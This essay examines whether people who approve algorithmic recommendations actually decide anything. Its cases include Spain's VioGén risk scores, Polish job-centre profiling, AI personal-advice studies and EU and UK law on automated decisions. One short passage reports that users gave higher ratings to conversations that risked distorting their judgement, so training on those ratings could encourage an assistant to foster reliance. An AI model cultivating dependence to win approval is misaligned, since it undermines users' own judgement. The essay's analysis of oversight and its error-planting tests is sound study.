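An assistant can ask for approval less often by learning from earlier answers. Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the system could offer a rule that allows messages to that person but still ask about new recipients. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A tired user may also accept the offered rule without reading it. A narrow rule at least limits the damage. "Always allow email" could let the assistant send an embarrassing message to anyone, while "Always allow messages to Sam"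 would limit that risk to messages sent to Sam.

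## When the recommendation becomes the decision

A user tapping "Allow" or an official clicking "Accept" doesn't prove that the person decided anything. But an organisation can then say that it had a "human in the loop", meaning that the software only made a recommendation and a person approved it.

### The human-in-the-loop argument

The argument that the person decided, and not the machine, has three premises:

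1. The person had the authority to settle the matter.
2. The person could have chosen otherwise.
3. The person weighed the case before choosing.

If all three are true, the recommendation was only one of the things the person took into account.

The first premise can be true on paper even when using the authority is risky. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research by Pozzi on NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. Doctors who prescribe against its recommendations may get a reputation as "overprescribers" and could lose their licences. A doctor who gives in to this pressure has still made a decision, but about what is safe for the doctor, and possibly nobody has decided what the patient needs.

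The second premise may not be necessary. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be responsible for a choice even if, without their knowledge, something would have stopped them from choosing differently. Suppose a police officer studies a case and agrees with the software's "medium" risk rating, unaware that the software would have rejected a lower one. The officer still made up their own mind. But the premise matters for oversight, because an officer who disagreed could not have lowered the rating.

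The third premise is the hardest to state precisely, and it seems too demanding if it rules out every decision made by habit or by rule. An official might check a tool's record, find it excellent and decide to follow it in routine cases. That is a real decision, and Jovchevski and colleagues accept that such deference can be rational. But it is a decision about the tool, and if an applicant asks why the office refused her, nobody there can answer from having considered her case.

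Weighing can also be too weak a condition, because an official might read every file and still agree with the software whatever the file contains. A better condition, which an employer can test, is that the official would have answered differently if the file had supported the opposite answer.

### Two officials

Ruth and Colin work in an office that awards housing grants. Software recommends approving or refusing each application, and Ruth and Colin each accept 98 of 100 recommendations. Ruth reads every file and rejects the other two recommendations because the files contradict them. Colin opens no files. He knows that managers worry about staff who accept everything, so he rejects two at random.

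Suppose that two of the recommendations each of them receives are wrong. Colin's random rejections will both land on correct recommendations about 96% of the time, which gives these results:

| | Ruth | Colin |
|---|---|---|
| 98 correct recommendations | Accepts 98 | Accepts 96 |
| 2 wrong recommendations | Rejects both | Accepts both |
| Total accepted | 98 | 98 |
| Applicants with the wrong result | 0 | 4 |

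The approval rate can't tell Ruth and Colin apart because it combines two kinds of acceptance:

approval rate = (share of recommendations that are right × share of those accepted) + (share that are wrong × share of those accepted)

Many combinations of these quantities give 98%. A target for overrides would not help either. If the office required five rejections per 100, Colin could reject three more at random, and Ruth would have to reject recommendations she believed were right.

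The office could instead plant five recommendations it knows are wrong, with the contrary evidence in the files. If Ruth catches four errors in five on average, her chance of missing all five is about 3 in 10,000. Colin would miss all five about 90% of the time. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans, and Anthropic swapped a dangerous command into its testers' approval prompts.

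The office would also have to count how often each official rejects correct recommendations, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It would have to stop the planted results before they reached real applicants. The planted errors would need to resemble real ones. If they were all wrong dates of birth, an official could pass by checking only dates of birth.

### Override rates in Spain

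Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer records which of 35 indicators, such as threats or extreme jealousy, are present. The software then assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much police protection the woman receives.

*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, reports that officers kept the software's score in 95% of cases. Eticas concludes that officers see the score as more than a recommendation and are delegating their agency to the system.

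The 95% doesn't establish this by itself. Officers may often agree with the score because they fill in the form, so it already reflects some of their own judgement. The audit also cites stronger evidence, a report that officers relied on the score more when the pandemic increased their workload. If they had kept scores only because they agreed with them after weighing the case, a heavier workload should have made little difference.

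Officers could also raise the score but not lower it, so the unchanged scores may include some that an officer considered too high. The rule is well justified because underestimating the danger can lead to a woman's death, while overestimating it takes up police time. But the second premise requires that officers be able to change the score in both directions.

The system's developers made part of the decision earlier still, when they set the boundaries between risk levels. One of their criteria was that the distribution of cases across levels should fit the resources available for protection. An officer who accepts a "low" score is therefore partly accepting a judgement about how many women the police can protect. In 2021, about 87% of active cases were in the two lowest levels.

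The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes a case in Madrid in 2022, when the algorithm VioGén rated Lobna Hemid's risk as low. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. Her death doesn't show whether the officers weighed her case, since careful officers might have made the same mistake. The Star also reports that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall.

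The 95% figure comes from a 2014 study, and the police have since changed the questionnaire and the software, so it is weak evidence of what officers do with the current version. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the official order that introduced VioGén-2 from 30 June 2025, reports more than 7.1 million risk assessments since 2007.

### Override rates in Poland

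From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, or "profiles", based on 24 pieces of information. The first group was for people likely to find work quickly. The job centres gave most of their help to the second group and, in practice, offered little to the third, whose members faced serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction.

The software was supposed to advise clerks, who would make the final choice. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that clerks overrode the result in just under one case in 100. In a later count, the share was below 4%. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Agreeing with the computer was also easier because they had to justify a decision only when they departed from its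 advice.

In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. This makes it unlikely that clerks accepted nearly every result because they found the software convincing. But the job centres were judging the whole system, and a clerk could think it a waste of time and still agree with most of the profiles.

*Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the German internet research institute HIIG, describes three ways clerks used the software. Many left the decision to the computer, others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. Clerks could make this adjustment by changing the answers they entered. If they then accepted the new result, they had overruled the software, but the statistics would not show an override.

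*How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that research on oversight has focused too much on the mental limitations of the people doing it. It identifies four other influences: policy, the organisation, professional standards and the technology itself. Policy was especially important in Poland. The ministry had tuned the formula to put 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, so even a clerk who weighed every case was using a formula designed to ration help.

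A low override rate does set a limit on how many errors staff can have corrected:

share of cases left wrong ≥ share of recommendations that are wrong − share overridden

The rate at which staff override recommendations is useful only to someone who also knows how often the software is wrong. If an audit finds that 10% of recommendations are wrong and staff override 1%, at least 9% of all cases keep a wrong recommendation, so human review can't be much of a safeguard, however conscientious the staff are. But if only 1% of recommendations are wrong, a 1% override rate could mean that staff caught every error.

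### Advice about one's own life

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to change careers has full authority to decide and no supervisor to fear. The main question is whether they weigh the advice.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial led by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant had a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed a personal question about health, careers or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who discussed a personal question said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

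Giving the model personal information about the participant raised the share who said they had followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The share was still 62% among participants with the most severe problems, and above 60% for advice that another language model rated as high-stakes. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people did not adjust their reliance to the stakes.

That may be true, but 75.6% is an acceptance rate and has the same weakness as Ruth's and Colin's 98%. Software screened every reply for harmful advice and replaced any it flagged, and the researchers later judged only 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful. If most of the advice was sensible, people who weighed it carefully would have followed most of it too. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and some may have counted things they would have done anyway.

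Some evidence suggests that people do weigh personal advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the badly justified advice. This design is closer to planting errors in Colin's files, although people who reject a poor argument can still accept a wrong answer that is well argued.

People who received advice on a personal question felt no better than people who chatted about hobbies. Their well-being was slightly lower immediately after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than people who did not, but this was equally true of hobby advice. Perhaps people who were ready to change something were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Because the trial had no group that skipped the chatbot, it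 can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped or neither did.

### Judgements and messages handed over

A single conversation about a career is different from asking a chatbot what to say at every turn of a relationship. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, looked for this second kind of reliance in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models classified the conversations, so the researchers did not have to read them.

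In one pattern, users left moral judgements to Claude. They asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and accepted the verdict. In another, they handed over personal decisions and actions. Some asked for the exact words of a romantic message, apparently sent it unchanged, and returned for the next one. The rate of severe cases for each pattern was between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

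About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, judgements or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues call this "potential" because handing over a task need not harm anyone. A user may send a message the assistant drafted unchanged because it expresses exactly what they mean. There was clearer evidence of harm in about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%), where users appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent drafted messages to partners or relatives and regretted it, writing "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

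These users had authority over the message, could have chosen not to send it, and may even have read it carefully. But they later felt the lack of their own judgement about whether it sounded like them, which none of the three premises quite covers.

The 0.018% figure is probably too low, because it counts only people who came back to the same conversation and told Claude. For the same reason, although the researchers found no confirmed harm from people letting Claude make moral judgements for them, this is weak evidence that there was none. Someone who adopts Claude's judgement of their partner may never realise that they would have reached a different one themselves.

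In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk. Training an assistant on such ratings could therefore encourage people to hand over more decisions.

### What the law counts as a decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Companies can appear to avoid the restriction by having one firm calculate a score and another make the decision.

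The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved a loan applicant whom a lender had turned down after receiving a score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave only general information and argued that its customers made the decisions. Without the ruling, the applicant would have had no way to get a fuller explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score either.

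The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. A lender with careful staff could show the same pattern, as Ruth does. A court applying the test to other systems may therefore need evidence of how staff use a score as well as how often they agree with it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI, such as software for credit scoring or policing, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Awareness may not prevent all the errors this bias causes, since training about them in Skitka's flight simulator reduced one kind but not the other.

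These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The United Kingdom has a more direct test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, is similar to the three premises. Under it, reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it along with the other information instead of applying it routinely.

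By this standard, only Ruth's involvement is meaningful, so the law would treat Colin's 100 cases as solely automated. Yet the office's records would look the same for both. To prove meaningful involvement, an office would need something like the planted errors, or at least records of which files its staff opened and how long they spent on them.

### Who takes the blame

A common criticism of oversight duties is that they shift blame to people who can't carry them out. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human operator takes the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that officials mostly can't oversee government algorithms in the way the rules require,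 and that these rules make flawed software look safe enough to use.

The Polish clerks had the final say, but they had little time to question the recommendation and reason to fear their supervisors if they overruled it. In Spain, Eticas found it unclear who is responsible for a woman's level of protection when officers can change her risk score but rarely do.

Defenders of oversight can reply that the law puts the main duties on organisations. Under the AI Act, the provider has to make oversight possible, and the organisation using the system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a clerk has three minutes for a file that takes twenty to read, the employer has failed in its duty. If the clerk were removed, the applicant would lose the one person placed to notice a mistake.

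This reply works only if someone checks the organisation. After a bad decision, the log records the clerk's name but not the missing seventeen minutes. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that people can oversee an algorithm before relying on that oversight. The grant office would have to plant errors and see whether staff caught them under their ordinary workload. If most of the staff missed most of the errors, the office could not count their approval as a safeguard, and it would have to give them more time, improve the software or stop using it.
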